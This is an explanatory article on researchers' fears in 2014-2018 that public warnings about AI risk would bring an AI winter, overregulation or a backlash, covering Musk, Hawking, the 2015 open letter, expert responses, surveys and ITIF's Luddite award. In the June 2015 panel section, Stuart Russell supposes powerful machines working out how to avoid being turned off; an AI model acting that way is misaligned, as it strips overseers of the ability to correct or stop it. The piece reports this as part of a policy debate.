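# Researchers' fears that warnings about AI risk would bring a backlash, overregulation or another AI winter

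## What did researchers fear that talk of AI risk would do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines able to do things people do with their minds, such as understanding speech or planning a route. In 2014 and early 2015 several famous people, most of them from outside the field, said publicly that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. A number of AI researchers answered that such risk warnings could do damage of their own. They feared one or more of these results:

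- an AI winter, a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after results disappoint high expectations;
- overregulation, meaning rules whose costs in lost benefits exceed the harm they prevent;
- a backlash, meaning broad public hostility to AI that shows in polls, protests, votes or a refusal to use it.

People often mentioned a backlash, overregulation and another AI winter together, but these are separate predictions, and someone could reasonably expect one and dismiss the others.

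### The warnings of 2014 and the letter of January 2015

Much of the dispute goes back to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the makers of a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual work, might be unable to control it. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On October 24, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. "We are summoning the demon," he said, and he compared AI's developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) also reported a less famous part of the answer, in which he said he was coming round to "some regulatory oversight", national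 and perhaps international.

The physicist Stephen Hawking followed on December 2. A BBC interviewer had asked him about his new speech software, which used a simple form of AI. Hawking called the AI of the day very useful, but said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it could redesign itself ever faster while humans evolve slowly. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted a calmer view from Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time".

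In early January 2015, about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organized the meeting and invited no reporters. On January 11 it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which expressed little alarm. The signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily, that an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", and that they wanted more research on making AI systems do what people want. They did not ask for a ban, a slowdown or a law, and their strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls". Musk, Hawking and Bostrom signed, as did leading mainstream AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. The campaign group Stop Killer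 Robots (2015) counted more than 4,000 signatures within a week.

Some of the press coverage was more alarming than the letter. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), on the technology site CNET, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave mankind, though Statt said this was decades away. Nothing in the letter supports the headline of the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, but the article itself summarized the letter fairly. Other outlets were sober throughout, as the headline of AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) suggests.

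Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, was exasperated. He told Popular Science for its article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the signatories had meant to calm the hysteria, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". But the interest in superintelligence did not come only from journalists. Days after the letter came out, Musk pledged $10 million for the institute to distribute as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial, and he spoke of outcomes from which civilization might never recover. Popular Science then added a note admitting that the article had underplayed the institute's concern.

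At the end of January, the field's main American conference met in Austin, Texas. CIO's *Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances* (2015) quoted Etzioni there, saying that the warnings "could set AI back" if people took them literally, and that he worried about research and its funding. He had signed the letter himself and called long-term attention to AI's future appropriate, but the one-liner about the demon bothered him. He thought it evoked a primal fear and started no discussion. He did not explain in those remarks how it could reduce research funding, but there are at least three ways it could.

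### Through disappointment to an AI winter

One fear was that warnings would bring on another AI winter by adding to hype, meaning claims that overstate what a technology can do or soon will do. Hype is usually hopeful, but frightening claims can be hype too. A warning that AI might end humanity implies that AI can become enormously powerful, and listeners may conclude that this will happen soon. Investors, governments and students then expect more than the research can deliver. When the systems turn out to be good only at narrower tasks, such as labeling photographs, disappointed funders leave, abandoning modest, useful projects along with the grandiose ones. Researchers had precedents for this fear, because AI had already gone through winters after earlier overpromising.

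The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report that drew on workshops with more than 150 experts, describes the later steps of the feared backlash. A bubble bursts when the technology cannot live up to unrealistic expectations, and the public then loses confidence in the technology and its advocates. The report attributes the bubble to utopian stories and to developers who promise too much, not to the people issuing warnings.

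Perhaps without intending to, they showed how much a warning about AI can sound like a promise. As an example of grand hopes for AI, they quoted a 2014 newspaper article in which Hawking and three other scientists wrote that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", although the article was a warning. In a passage that the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) reprinted, the four scientists imagined aliens announcing that they would arrive in a few decades and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. The scientists thought the world was treating AI in more or less the same way.

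The argument is weakest where it relies on the word "soon". Hawking said that the AI of his day posed no threat. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed the letter, wrote in The Conversation that his colleagues had been predicting human-like AI in 30 or 40 years for the past 30 or 40 years, and that he would say the same. An investor who believed either man would not have expected quick returns. So the argument depends more on what people heard, probably from headlines, than on what the warnings contained. There is also a simpler explanation for inflated hopes. In *AI in the UK*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2018) reported the view of two witnesses, Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič, that research scientists often exaggerated AI's potential in order to win prestigious grants.

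### Through lawmakers to overregulation

Researchers also feared that warnings would lead to overregulation, even if AI disappointed no one. Warnings would frighten lawmakers, either directly or through their voters. Knowing little about the technology, lawmakers would then write broad rules against a danger that is remote or unreal. Those rules would bind existing AI, such as diagnostic software or driverless cars, and companies would drop useful products or launch them in another country. The Royal Society paper describes both the direct effect on lawmakers and the effect through voters, and adds a lesser harm, the time officials would spend regulating something that needs no regulation.

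The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, hosted by Stanford University, convenes a panel of experts every five years to review the field. The first panel, whose 17 members included Etzioni, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind in its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The panel still expected pressure for "tougher" regulation, and thought that misunderstanding amid "scare-mongering" could turn people against technologies that might benefit everyone. It wrote that rules that stifled innovation or moved it elsewhere would be "similarly counterproductive".

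The panel accepted regulation but wanted separate rules for each industry, arguing that AI has no clear definition and that its risks differ from one use to another. It also wanted governments to hire people who understood the technology, since officials without that knowledge could refuse a promising application or approve a dangerous one on the industry's word. To show how strict rules can defeat their own purpose, the panel cited a comparison of privacy law in the United States and four European countries. Detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines, which discouraged both innovation and good privacy protection. Looser goals with firm enforcement, as in Germany and the United States, had worked better.

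In 2015, warnings about AI risk seemed unlikely to lead to strict laws, because hardly anyone was asking for them. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) quoted a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that skeptics and worried researchers alike opposed bans on AI research. By 2025, a lawmaker could propose a strict law without misunderstanding the warnings, because some people who warned about AI risk were asking for one. That year the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

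### Through the public to a backlash

Researchers also feared that warnings would turn the public against AI, which could hold it back without any action by lawmakers, at least at first. Frightened people might refuse to use AI, object when a hospital or a school adopts it, protest against it, or stop supporting public money for research. Good systems would then go unused and research would slow. In *Scary Robots*, a 2019 paper on British attitudes to AI, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal gave better medical diagnosis as an example of a benefit that exaggerated fear might prevent. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel said that if society met AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps could slow its development or drive it underground, and so impede even the work of making it safe.

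In Britain the usual comparison was with genetically modified (GM) food. The physicist and broadcaster Jim Al-Khalili made it in IT Pro's *AI revolution at risk of 'fear-driven public backlash'*. He argued that if the public became disengaged, political leaders would give AI less priority and necessary regulation might come too late. This is close to the opposite of the fear of overregulation, although both worries begin with a frightened public.

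Witnesses to the House of Lords committee also made the GM comparison, and by December 2017 its members were planning to ask whether the AI community was right to fear that "scaremongering" would damage trust, according to UK Parliament's *What do the public need to know about AI* (2017). The committee's own account of the GM case, in *AI in the UK*, only partly supports the comparison. In that account, companies had struggled to show consumers any benefit, and people came to believe large corporations would be the main winners, but there is no mention of warnings of catastrophe.

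### What would count as evidence

An AI winter requires AI to disappoint, so it won't come if the systems keep improving and earning money, however wild the expectations were. Overregulation and backlash can happen even if AI works well, and may well become more likely as it improves, because people will find warnings about capable machines easier to believe. A long boom in AI investment would therefore be strong evidence against the predicted winter but hardly any against the other two predictions.

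| Feared outcome | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI winter | Funding falls after results disappoint, and funders trace their inflated hopes to the warnings | Funding keeps growing, or it falls after companies and researchers broke promises of their own |
| Overregulation | A law's sponsors cite loss of control or extinction, and the law blocks useful work without preventing comparable harm | Lawmakers act for other reasons, such as privacy or fraud, or the law costs little |
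| Backlash | Hostility rises after the warnings, and people who reject AI give loss of control as their reason | Hostility stays flat, or people give other reasons, such as jobs |

Evidence for each feared outcome has to connect it to the warnings. That is hard to do for a backlash, because fear of intelligent machines is much older than 2014. Sonia Chernova, a roboticist, told a CIO reporter that Americans who learned her profession inevitably joked that she was going to take over the world, while people in Japan hoped for a robot to help around the house. She blamed films and video games. Accidents are another possible cause. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel expected AI systems' errors to provoke a backlash from users, and cited the first death in a self-driving car, in 2016, as the kind of event that shapes opinion.

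Surveys can measure some of these fears separately. Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in the UK on eight ideas about AI. The idea that computers might become more powerful than humans was familiar to 44% of respondents, and 45% were concerned about it. The idea that machines might replace humans in jobs and relationships was familiar to 55%, and 51% were concerned about it. So the fear closest to the risk warnings was common, but not the largest. A single survey cannot show where a fear came from. To find that out, researchers would need to repeat the same questions over several years, or run an experiment in which only some people read a warning.

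Overregulation is probably the hardest of the three to judge. Analysts can roughly estimate what a rule costs in delayed products and lost investment, but they also have to weigh the harm it prevents, and for a rule against runaway AI that harm is a catastrophe nobody has observed. A very expensive rule could be worth having if the danger is real, but otherwise even a cheap one is a waste. Two people who disagree about whether the warnings were true can therefore agree on every measurable effect of such a law and still disagree about whether it is overregulation.

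## Which researchers voiced the fear, and how common was it?

Between 2015 and 2018, several well-known AI researchers said publicly that risk warnings could harm their field. Most of them worried about bad regulation or a frightened and confused public. Oren Etzioni and the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan came closest to predicting that the warnings would make AI lose its funding, but neither explained in much detail how. Other researchers thought the warnings were wrong but did not call them harmful, and some wanted more study of the risks or more regulation of AI.

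### Etzioni in Austin

Etzioni made his remark that the warnings "could set AI back" at the January 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Sharon Gaudin's Computerworld report on the conference began by attributing the worry about slower research to the AI researchers and industry analysts there, but Etzioni is the only person in the article who expresses it.

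Gaudin quoted three other researchers on whether the danger was real. John Bresina, a computer scientist at NASA, said people control what they program, and that nobody could yet write a program that learns as a child does. Sonia Chernova saw no basis for alarm, though she thought scientists should discuss how future advances might affect society. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation called a robot that could reason its way to defeating humans "really science fiction", but she too said researchers had a responsibility to discuss potential harm.

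Parker's silence about money is weak evidence that the warnings were not putting grants at risk. She directed the foundation's division for intelligent systems, a major source of grants for academic AI research in the United States, and would have been among the first to know if the warnings were threatening grants. But Musk had made his remark about the demon only three months earlier, and Gaudin may have left things out.

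### Kaplan's case, and two critics with a different one

In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, Kaplan (2017) objected to the popular story that machines will surpass people, take their jobs and perhaps escape control and kill everyone. He thought this story could delay or derail practical applications and push public policy in unhelpful directions. He blamed respected public figures, most of them outside the field, for tolerating press reports that presented each advance as a leap toward human-level intelligence. He also blamed developers who gave their systems human voices and faces. IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show Jeopardy!, had seemed pleased with its victory, and Kaplan thought this encouraged viewers to read too much into it.

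Kaplan wanted to describe AI as ordinary automation, a continuation of something that began with the industrial revolution. People could then judge its benefits and dangers more easily, and the field might soften its "self-destructive cycles of hype and disappointment". He came close to saying there that frightening stories could help bring on an AI winter. His article is good evidence that he was worried, but it gives little reason to think he was right, because he named no product that fear had delayed and no law that it had made worse. He still wanted some limits on developers, and proposed that autonomous systems pass certification exams before release, much as cars go through crash tests.

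Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), writing in the same magazine in *AI Dangers*, were at least as dismissive of superintelligence. They complained that the media had "grossly distorted and hyped" the open letter of January 2015. They thought superintelligence was exceedingly unlikely in the foreseeable future, and said most leading researchers agreed. They argued that recent successes had come on narrow tasks, mostly where researchers had large amounts of labeled data, and that AI does not improve at the same rate as chips get faster.

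Dubhashi and Lappin disbelieved the warnings, but their article should not count as an example of the fear, because they did not predict that the warnings would reduce funding, produce bad laws or turn the public against AI. They were more alarmed about jobs than Kaplan, who expected the economy to keep replacing lost occupations. They cited estimates that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs in countries such as the United States and Sweden within a few decades, and they wanted government planners to prepare for it.

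### The Stanford panel

The first One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel voiced the fear as a group, warning in its 2016 report of both ill-informed regulation and public suspicion. Its members included Etzioni, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and people from Microsoft, Alphabet and several leading universities. They wrote that inappropriate regulation would be "a tragic mistake" and recommended rules that encourage useful innovation instead of "more" or "stricter" ones.

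The panel thought ignorance would cause the regulation it feared. It complained about frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels and fantastic predictions in the popular press, but in its overview it did not blame Musk, Hawking or anyone else who had issued a warning. It also encouraged public debate about privacy and about who benefits from AI, and it asked governments and companies to spend more on studying AI's security, fairness and effects on society.

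All 17 members accepted the joint report's wording, but that doesn't mean each of them would have raised the subject unprompted. The acknowledgments thank the head of the study's standing committee for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", so some of the sentences were probably compromises.

### Musk asks for regulation

On July 15, 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilization (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*). He wanted governments to regulate AI without waiting for a disaster. Researchers who feared overregulation now had an actual call for regulation to object to, and journalists asked a number of them to respond.

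Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of AAAI, said that Musk's megaphone was "rather unnecessarily distorting the public debate". He thought people should discuss AI's effects on society, but that Musk kept drawing them toward far-fetched takeover scenarios. He pointed to the Obama administration's 2016 report on AI, which he said made positive recommendations about regulation and did not share Musk's worries about superintelligence. He did not predict a loss of funding. In Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*, three other researchers reacted to the warnings without mentioning any harm from them. François Chollet of Google doubted that AI created new threats, his colleague David Ha said the most advanced AI did not impress him, and Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington tweeted only a sigh.

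Etzioni was blunter about regulation than he had been in Austin. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) quotes him as saying that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He called Musk's obsession a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, and he wanted better public education instead of a new regulatory agency. Yet on September 1 he published an article in The New York Times titled *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He had probably objected to a regulator for AI as a whole but could accept rules for particular uses, though he may have changed his mind over the summer.

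Brooks thought Musk's request had no content. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he would rather discuss regulating the self-driving system in Musk's own cars. In an interview with TechCrunch, which another site reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), he argued that there is no reason to have a regulation that changes nothing, and that supporters of one that does change something should be able to name the behavior they want to change. This is a good objection to a vague request, but it barely addresses whether a specific rule would do harm, and it no longer applies once somebody proposes one.

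Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, told the same audience that the worrying thing was the needless stoking of fears about a dystopian future. In the remarks Axios printed, he did not say what he expected those fears to lead to.

The writer Martin Ford, who is not an AI researcher, told Scharping that Musk's concern was legitimate, though the danger was probably at least 30 to 50 years away. Unusually, he combined this view with opposition to immediate regulation, because the United States was competing with China.

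### Fears of a winter

Researchers who talked about another AI winter in these years mostly blamed promises that couldn't be kept. In an early 2015 interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Yann LeCun said his least favorite description of deep learning was that it "works just like the brain". Deep learning is the method behind most recent AI, in which programmers train many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. LeCun thought the comparison to the brain was dangerous because it made deep learning seem magical, which led to hype. In the passage excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that AI had gone through its winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". That criticism applies most directly to people who were selling or promoting AI. It would extend to Musk and Hawking only if listeners took their warnings as claims about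 what AI could soon do.

In a September essay, Brooks (2017) saw "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly, and about jobs. He argued that mistaken predictions make people afraid of things that will not happen, and he compared those who wanted to regulate research to Chicken Little, the character who thinks the sky is falling. He praised Etzioni's article in The New York Times for discussing rules on how people use AI rather than rules on research.

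Brooks also wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were, he believed, doing so again. He expected the resulting disappointment to bring a blowback against large companies whose marketing he called delusional. He worried that warnings about AI risk could instead cause needless fear and bad rules.

By 2018 some scientists were openly worried about an AI winter. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) traced the worry to self-driving cars. General Motors had promised a fully autonomous car for 2019 and Ford for 2021, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Critics such as the researcher Filip Piekniewski also thought that progress in deep learning had slowed. The article presents Musk as an optimist because he had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the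 road by 2018. If a winter had followed, it would have been easier to attribute to his promises about cars than to his warnings about AI risk.

Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, is a less clear case. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but his point was that the danger was distant. He wrote about the public's reaction later, in letters from 2025 and 2026. *AI Winter Sets In*, published in his newsletter, The Batch, around 2019, described a possible collapse of funding and attributed it to promises "inflated by businesses and researchers". Investors hardly seemed discouraged at the time, as venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, over 70% more than the year before.

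### Researchers who drew another lesson

In 2015, Thomas Dietterich was AAAI's president and Eric Horvitz was a former president, so they had as much reason as anyone to worry about the field's reputation. They also doubted claims about superintelligence. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published that year, they wrote that the field had made surprisingly little progress toward general intelligence. They thought that an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs ever smarter versions of itself, conflicted with what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms.

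They nonetheless wanted computer scientists to keep investigating how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and far off. An autonomous system with access to financial markets or to machines that make biological molecules could be dangerous, they pointed out, without being especially intelligent. They put more weight on five nearer problems:

- programming errors;
- cyberattacks;
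- systems that follow an instruction too literally, such as a car that drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport quickly;
- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine;
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

Dietterich and Horvitz asked companies and government agencies to give more attention to several of these problems. They treated public concern as a reason for more research, whereas Etzioni feared it would reduce research. They also wanted an open, two-way channel between researchers and the public. Etzioni and Kaplan wanted better communication too, but mainly so that the public would stop believing exaggerations.

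Other researchers thought that regulation could prevent a backlash. In evidence for the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory said that people trust airlines partly because governments regulate them heavily and investigate every accident properly. Philip Nelson, speaking for the country's research funders, expected AI to need something like the Civil Aviation Authority. Innovate UK, a government agency that supports new technology, reported that researchers and companies were asking for a legal and ethical framework so that they could plan.

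The same committee heard the opposite worry from Rob Buckingham, a roboticist, who did not want "too much red tape" around driverless cars before people understood the problems. The trade association techUK also warned that early regulation could stifle innovation. In the evidence the committee quoted, neither blamed talk of superintelligence. People in most new industries worry about premature rules, and some AI researchers would probably have done so even without Musk's warnings.

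Toby Walsh told Scharping that Musk's remarks were alarmist, but that Musk was right to want governments to start regulating AI. Walsh wanted governments to deal with the "stupid AI" already in use, including biased algorithms, weapons that choose their own targets, and systems that threaten privacy. He doubted that technology companies could be left to regulate themselves.

### How common was the fear?

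The House of Lords committee made the strongest claim about how common the fear was, writing in *AI in the UK* that "many AI researchers" were concerned that overly negative or outlandish depictions of AI could trigger a public backlash and make their work harder. The footnote cites three submissions, from a transport technology center, an academic named Malcolm Fisk and Innovate UK. For the comparison with genetically modified crops, *AI in the UK* cites a member of the House of Lords, University College London and the Royal Academy of Engineering. For the related complaint that Hollywood and the press had given the public an unduly negative view of AI, it cites Walsh, one other academic, the online grocer Ocado and a foundation for responsible robotics.

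The footnotes cite ten submissions for the three claims, and Walsh is the only prominent AI researcher named in them. The committee may have cited only examples, and a university's submission can represent many people, but "many" was the committee's impression rather than a count. Some witnesses also blamed the researchers themselves. The statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why researchers were not working with the media to get better stories published, and Jerry Fishenden warned that hype had damaged the field's credibility before.

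The table sets out the main statements by their feared effect and by what each speaker held responsible.

| Date | Who | Feared effect | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Etzioni | Slower research, less funding | Frightening one-liners such as Musk's |
| Early 2015 | LeCun | Hype, which had led to earlier winters | Claims that AI works like the brain |
| September 2016 | Stanford panel | Ill-informed regulation, public suspicion | Misunderstanding of AI |
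| 2017 | Kaplan | Delayed applications, bad policy, disappointment | Public figures, the press and some developers |
| July 2017 | Kambhampati | Distorted public debate | Musk |
| July 2017 | Pratt | Needless public fear | Talk of a dystopian future |
| September 2017 | Brooks | Needless fear, regulation of research | Mistaken predictions |
| April 2018 | Witnesses to the House of Lords | Public backlash | Hollywood and the press |

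Only a few of these statements are clearly aimed at Musk. The others are about a wider mix of films, headlines, marketing, misunderstanding and risk warnings. Robert Atkinson is not in the table because he was not an AI researcher. He was president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that gave the "Luddite" award.

Walsh had surveyed about 300 researchers by July 2017, but the result he gave Scharping doesn't show how many shared the fear. Most respondents expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years, and someone who expects that might consider the warnings harmful or might just ignore them.

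A 2025 AAAI report on the future of AI research included survey questions about hype and its effects. The report's panel of 24 researchers collected the views of 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). About 67% of the 475 were academics and 19% worked for companies, by researcher Teun van der Weij's count. Brooks chaired the chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Of those who answered the chapter's questions, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matched reality, and 90% chose some way in which the mismatch was hindering research.

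The 90% figure combines three complaints. 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research, 12% that theoretical work was suffering, and 4% that fewer students wanted to go into academic research. The panel's questions for this chapter did not ask about risk warnings, regulation or a loss of funding, so the figure doesn't measure the old fear. A researcher who complains that hype drives the direction of research may well be describing a field with plenty of money, most of it going to one kind of work.

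The question was also leading, because the panel asked how the mismatch was hindering research, not whether it was. Only 36% of the respondents, about 170 people, answered this part of the survey, so the 90% amounts to roughly a third of everyone surveyed. The panel itself cautioned that these people were self-selected. The answers suggest that Etzioni's preferred remedy was popular, at least among researchers who cared about the subject, since 87% of those who answered wanted the field to educate the public, the press and investors about the variety of AI methods and research.

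Most of the evidence from 2014 to 2018 consists of quotations in the press and a few essays. These show that prominent researchers held the fear, when they expressed it and roughly what they expected, but they don't reliably show how many others agreed. Reporters usually called for a rebuttal after Musk had said something dramatic, and they often called the same people. Etzioni and Brooks appear repeatedly, and both also sat on the Stanford panel. A researcher with no strong opinion would seldom have been quoted. But the quotations could also understate how common the fear was, because someone worried about a grant might prefer not to tell a journalist that the field's funding was fragile.

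## Why were Musk, Hawking and others called Luddites in 2015?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to people who had warned that AI could doom humanity, including Musk and Hawking. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the word now describes anyone who seems to oppose technology. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, thought the warnings would frighten policymakers and the public out of supporting AI. Atkinson trained in city and regional planning, and his policy institute chose the label, not a group of machine learning researchers. ITIF favors policies that promote new technologies and, as Silicon UK noted in its story on the nominations, opposes policies that limit what companies may do.

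### The panel of June 2015

Atkinson had already made the charge in person six months earlier, at a public discussion ITIF held in Washington on June 30, 2015. The invitation, ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), mentioned critics who thought the fears were "ungrounded in reality and detrimental to technological progress". Atkinson went on to make both complaints.

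Three of the other four speakers were academics: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon; and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. The fourth, Nate Soares, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI safe.

Atkinson expected AI to relieve poverty and cure diseases. He wanted AI research to double or triple, and he thought apocalyptic talk made that less likely. According to InsideSources, he scolded his fellow panelists for earlier statements suggesting to policymakers and the media that "we could all die". FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some of them of advocating Luddism. Still, according to ITIF's summary of the event, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, he agreed that people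 should already be working on safety precautions. He worried that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or create a backlash that would halt progress.

Nobody on the panel had asked for a halt. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" Soares said. He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them conform to human goals. He told Atkinson that if there were a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race, it "would be a huge frickin' deal". He used the figure as a hypothetical to argue that even a fairly small chance of extinction would matter more than the damage Atkinson feared. A critic could answer that the chance was far smaller, or that public warnings did nothing to reduce it, but not that research budgets mattered more. Soares agreed that the press coverage was sensational, and said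 he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

Russell said that AI would threaten humanity only if people made it a threat, and that too few researchers were working to prevent that. He thought powerful machines could be dangerous unless their goals matched human ones, especially if the machines worked out how to avoid being turned off. He expected matching the goals to be difficult, partly because people disagree about values.

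Veloso's views were closest to Atkinson's. She doubted that anyone would soon combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, and she disliked the idea of limiting innovation. She pointed out that even a hair dryer carries some danger. But she too wanted more money for research on how to build protections into AI. Arkin wanted people from outside the field involved because, he said, AI researchers and roboticists were "an arrogant crew" who thought they knew best. After the event he suggested that applicants for National Science Foundation grants explain the social implications of their work, though without an ethics panel to judge the answers. The panelists' guesses about how long it would take machines to surpass human intelligence ranged from 5 to 150 years.

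In the accounts that ITIF, InsideSources and FedScoop published, none of the three academics agreed with Atkinson that the warnings were harming AI. Atkinson, a policy expert, made the charge of Luddism to a panel made up mostly of AI researchers.

### Ten nominees and a public vote

On December 21, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees for its annual award for the worst obstruction of technological progress. They included "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse and the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", whose supporters again included Hawking, along with the linguist Noam Chomsky. ITIF's complaint was much wider than AI. It also nominated the Center for Food Safety for fighting genetically modified food, several states for limiting license plate readers or red light cameras, and the paper industry for opposing electronic labels. In the accompanying report, ITIF (2015) wrote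 that modern Luddites had replaced sledgehammers with "bad ideas", which it considered more powerful.

The nominations came at an awkward time, because Musk's company SpaceX launched a rocket and landed it safely the same day, as the risk researcher Andrew Maynard (2015) pointed out in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite*. Musk had also just helped to found OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, whose backers had committed $1 billion. The 2014 award had gone to four states for stopping Tesla, another of Musk's companies, from selling its cars directly to customers, according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015).

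Atkinson's first reason for the nomination was that the danger was too remote to worry about yet. *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (Price, 2015) quoted the nominee report as saying that there was some debate about whether AI would ever become fully autonomous, but no debate that this was "more like a century than a decade" away.

His second reason was the threat to research funding. He thought doomsday scenarios made it harder for the public, policymakers and scientists to support AI research, and that a continued campaign could end all funding except money for controlling AI. In an explanation quoted by the Kurzweil Library, he asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

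This is a more specific account than Etzioni's or Kaplan's of how warnings might lead to the field losing its funding. A politician who votes for a research budget risks blame if the research ends badly, and may find it safer to vote no. That is plausible, but a politician who believed that AI could become that powerful might also want to fund the research, either to influence it or to keep another country from developing such AI first.

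ITIF let the public choose the winner from the ten nominees in an online vote. On January 19, 2016, it announced that the AI alarmists had come first with 27%, a clear win in a field of ten, but only among people who chose to vote in a think tank's poll. Atkinson said in the announcement that the alarmists' scenarios spooked policymakers and the public, which was "likely to erode support for more research, development, and adoption". He gave no example of a grant, investment or product that AI had already lost.

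"Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not," ITIF quoted Atkinson as saying of Musk and Hawking. He called them pioneers of science and technology, and said it was hard to think of anyone who had invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including safety research. But he complained that they had given "aid and comfort" to people who really did oppose technology, and that Musk's remark about the demon "takes us two steps back". In comments to CNET that ITIF (2016) reposted, Atkinson called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite". He saw nothing wrong with asking for AI to be developed safely, but said "their tone scares people".

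Atkinson agreed that Musk and Hawking were not trying to hold AI back, which is hard to reconcile with the award. According to Price, ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", a definition that depends on intent. Atkinson's remaining argument was a prediction about how other people would react to Musk and Hawking.

### What the first Luddites wanted

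ITIF's definition does not fit the first Luddites very well either. The Dish's *The Luddite Myth* (2011) excerpted an account by the journalist Richard Conniff, who argued that their enemy was manufacturers who used machines to get around standard labor practices, not technology itself. Kevin Binfield, a scholar who has written about the Luddites, told Conniff that they wanted machines that made high-quality goods, run by trained workers on decent wages.

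Many Luddites were skilled users of textile machinery, according to Fortune (2023), looking back at the award. They were also hungry, because food prices were high and wages were shrinking. Binfield, on a page for Murray State University, describes the machines as the easiest targets for their anger. A large strike was impractical because workshops were scattered over different regions. Workers had been breaking machines for the same reason since the 17th century, a practice the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot".

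The Luddites were fighting over wages, training and the quality of goods, whereas Musk and Hawking had warned of machines that nobody could control. People who warned that automation would destroy jobs were a much closer match to the Luddites, and ITIF had nominated some of them too. Its 2014 list included media and pundits who claimed that robots were killing jobs.

### Russell and Tegmark's reply

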